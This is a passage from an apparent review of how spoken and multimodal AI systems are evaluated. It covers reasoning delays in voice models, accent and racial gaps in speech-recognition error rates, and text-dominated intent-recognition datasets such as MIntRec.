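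Lin and colleagues doubt that more time would help, because one model's "thinking" mode delayed its reply from 2.4 seconds to 15 without improving its accuracy. But that model got fewer than 2% of the questions right in either mode, so it is a poor test of what a capable model could do with more time. Their cascade, which used GPT-5 for the reasoning, is better evidence. It took 10.5 seconds to start speaking and solved nearly ten times as many maths problems as GPT-realtime.

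The cascade still scored 16 points lower than GPT-5 did in writing. Lin and colleagues attribute most of this gap to the smaller model that turned GPT-5's reasoning into speech. That model also caused the cascade to get only 0.2% of the questions about long documents right, compared with 80.8% for typed GPT-5. Those questions required exact wording.

Developers have since found ways to avoid choosing between speed and reasoning. GPT-Live-1 can keep up a conversation while other models do the harder reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*. Comparing typed and spoken questions on such a system would partly test the models behind it. On some tasks, the choice of route already makes little difference. On Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*, an ElevenLabs cascade completed 90.5% of tasks and GPT-Realtime-2 completed 89.8%,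 well within the margin of error.

The evidence about training data is the thinnest, because companies don't publish what they train on. *Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models* (2026) compares models of the same size trained on the same amount of data, some on speech alone and some on speech with text. The models that produced text alongside their speech made much more sense. This suggests that a shortage of recordings isn't the whole explanation, and that text helps a model organise what it says. Wang and colleagues infer from their scores that models trained mainly on speech do badly with other sounds, which is plausible, but they couldn't inspect the training data either.

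### Speech recognition by accent and dialect

The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of words the program gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words the person said. In 2020 Koenecke and colleagues had programs from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft transcribe interviews with Black and white Americans. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026). The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, so differences in grammar and vocabulary couldn't explain it. The researchers traced it to the part of the programs that matches sounds to words. Anyone who used such transcripts as data, for example to study complaints to a call centre, would find nearly twice as many errors per word in what Black callers said as in what white callers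 said.

Accent gaps in error rates shrank significantly between 2021 and 2025 in only two of the eight sets of recordings that Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested in *Connecting the Dots*, although many developers had expected larger models to close such gaps. They ran 16 recognisers from that period on the recordings, which were mostly of people reading set texts aloud. In each set they compared a standard accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English against standard southern British English, to 26, for Vietnamese English against mainstream American.

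New recognisers sometimes did much worse than old ones on minority accents. On one set of recordings of Ugandan speakers, a 2023 system from Meta had an error rate 65 points higher than the system released before it. This is probably because developers seldom check for accents, which only 12 of the 61 evaluations they published for these recognisers took into account.

The design probably exaggerates the problem somewhat. The worst accent was picked after the scores were known, so its score reflects some bad luck as well as real difficulty. With only 16 recognisers, a moderate improvement over time would not have been statistically significant. The study is good evidence that large gaps still existed in 2025, but weaker evidence that they aren't shrinking. Most of the speakers had learned English as a second language, so the study doesn't update Koenecke's figures for Black Americans.

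Error rates leave out people whose language a speech recogniser doesn't support. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) points out that a system may not offer Wolof, Igbo or Haitian Creole, so speakers of those languages have no transcripts to score.

Accents affect whether a system completes a task, as well as how accurately it transcribes speech. When Ray and colleagues replaced the American callers in their shopping tasks with callers who had other accents, the completion rate fell by 18 percentage points for xAI's system, 11 for OpenAI's and 1 for Google's. The voices were synthetic and there were only 114 tasks, so the figures are rough. But if Google's system really was almost unaffected, speech systems can avoid these losses.

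### When one channel is enough

Giving a system the same question in typed and spoken form can reveal a weakness. Datasets that combine channels can hide weaknesses, because a system may score well without using every channel.

The best-known case is VQA, an early collection of questions about photographs. In 2017 Goyal and colleagues reported that for questions beginning "Do you see a", a program could score 87% by always answering "yes", without reading the rest of the question or looking at the picture. This worked because the people who wrote the questions could see the picture, and they rarely asked about things, such as a clock tower, that weren't in it.

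That result describes the data and doesn't prove that any particular model ignored the pictures. To find that out, a researcher has to change the picture and see whether the answer changes. Goyal and colleagues built this test into the dataset by finding, for each question, a similar photograph with a different answer. A model that ignored the pictures would give the same answer to both and get at least one wrong. The models of the time did significantly worse on the new version.

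The two intention-recognition datasets in *Text Takes Over*, MIntRec and MIntRec2.0, have a similar problem. They consist of video clips of people joking, thanking, complaining and so on. Given only the words, Mistral-7B classified 82.9% of the test clips correctly in MIntRec and 65.2% in MIntRec2.0. The best systems that also used sound and pictures got 72.8% and 58.6%.

Some of that lead comes from Mistral's size, since the combined systems relied on BERT, a much smaller language model. BERT scored 70.8% and 57.1% on its own, so adding sound and pictures raised its scores by only about 2 points.

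The researchers hid the channels in every combination and recorded the smallest set with which a combined system could classify each clip. Over 90% of the clips needed the text, but text alone was enough for only 70% of the clips in MIntRec and 58% in MIntRec2.0, so the other channels mattered for a large minority.

These percentages depend on the system as well as the clips. If a system is bad at reading faces, a clip that a person could classify from the picture will count as needing text. The same caution applies to a 2025 study of questions about videos by Park and colleagues, which, according to Wang and colleagues, scored how much each channel contributes to the answers. For MIntRec, people reviewed a sample of clips from each collection and judged that the words were enough for 82% in one and 81% in the other, so the data do lean heavily towards text.

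To rebalance the collections, the researchers trained three systems on the words alone and deleted every clip that at least two of them classified correctly. They also dropped categories, such as thanks and apologies, that had hardly any clips left. This left 505 of 2,224 clips in MIntRec and 4,192 of 9,304 in MIntRec2.0. The table gives the scores for MIntRec, including those for a random selection of the same size as the rebalanced one.

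| System | All clips | Random selection | Rebalanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, words only | 70.8% | 67.6% | 16.7% |
| Mistral-7B, words only | 82.9% | 72.2% | 32.4% |
| SDIF, words, sound and pictures | 72.8% | 59.4% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o, words only | 60.4% | 73.1% | 44.9% |
| GPT-4o, words and still pictures | 59.5% | 63.0% | 52.9% |

The random selection rules out the smaller number of clips as the main cause of the fall. But deleting the clips that text systems get right guarantees that similar systems will do badly on the rest, whatever the data were like. It also leaves a higher share of clips with doubtful labels. For instance, "Anyway, Zephra asked me to set up a call" is labelled "inform", though "arrange" seems just as good.

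The two GPT-4o rows are more informative. Adding still pictures didn't improve GPT-4o's score on the full collection, but it added 8 points on the rebalanced one. That gain is only about nine clips, but in MIntRec2.0 the pictures added 4.5 points, or about 40 clips. Some clips do seem to need the picture, and the original collections had too few of them to show the benefit.

Adding examples, as Goyal did, is slower than deleting them, but it doesn't select examples according to which systems fail on them. The equivalent for speech would be to record the same words said in different ways, such as "Great job" once as praise and once as a taunt. A system that used only the words would get at least one of the two wrong.
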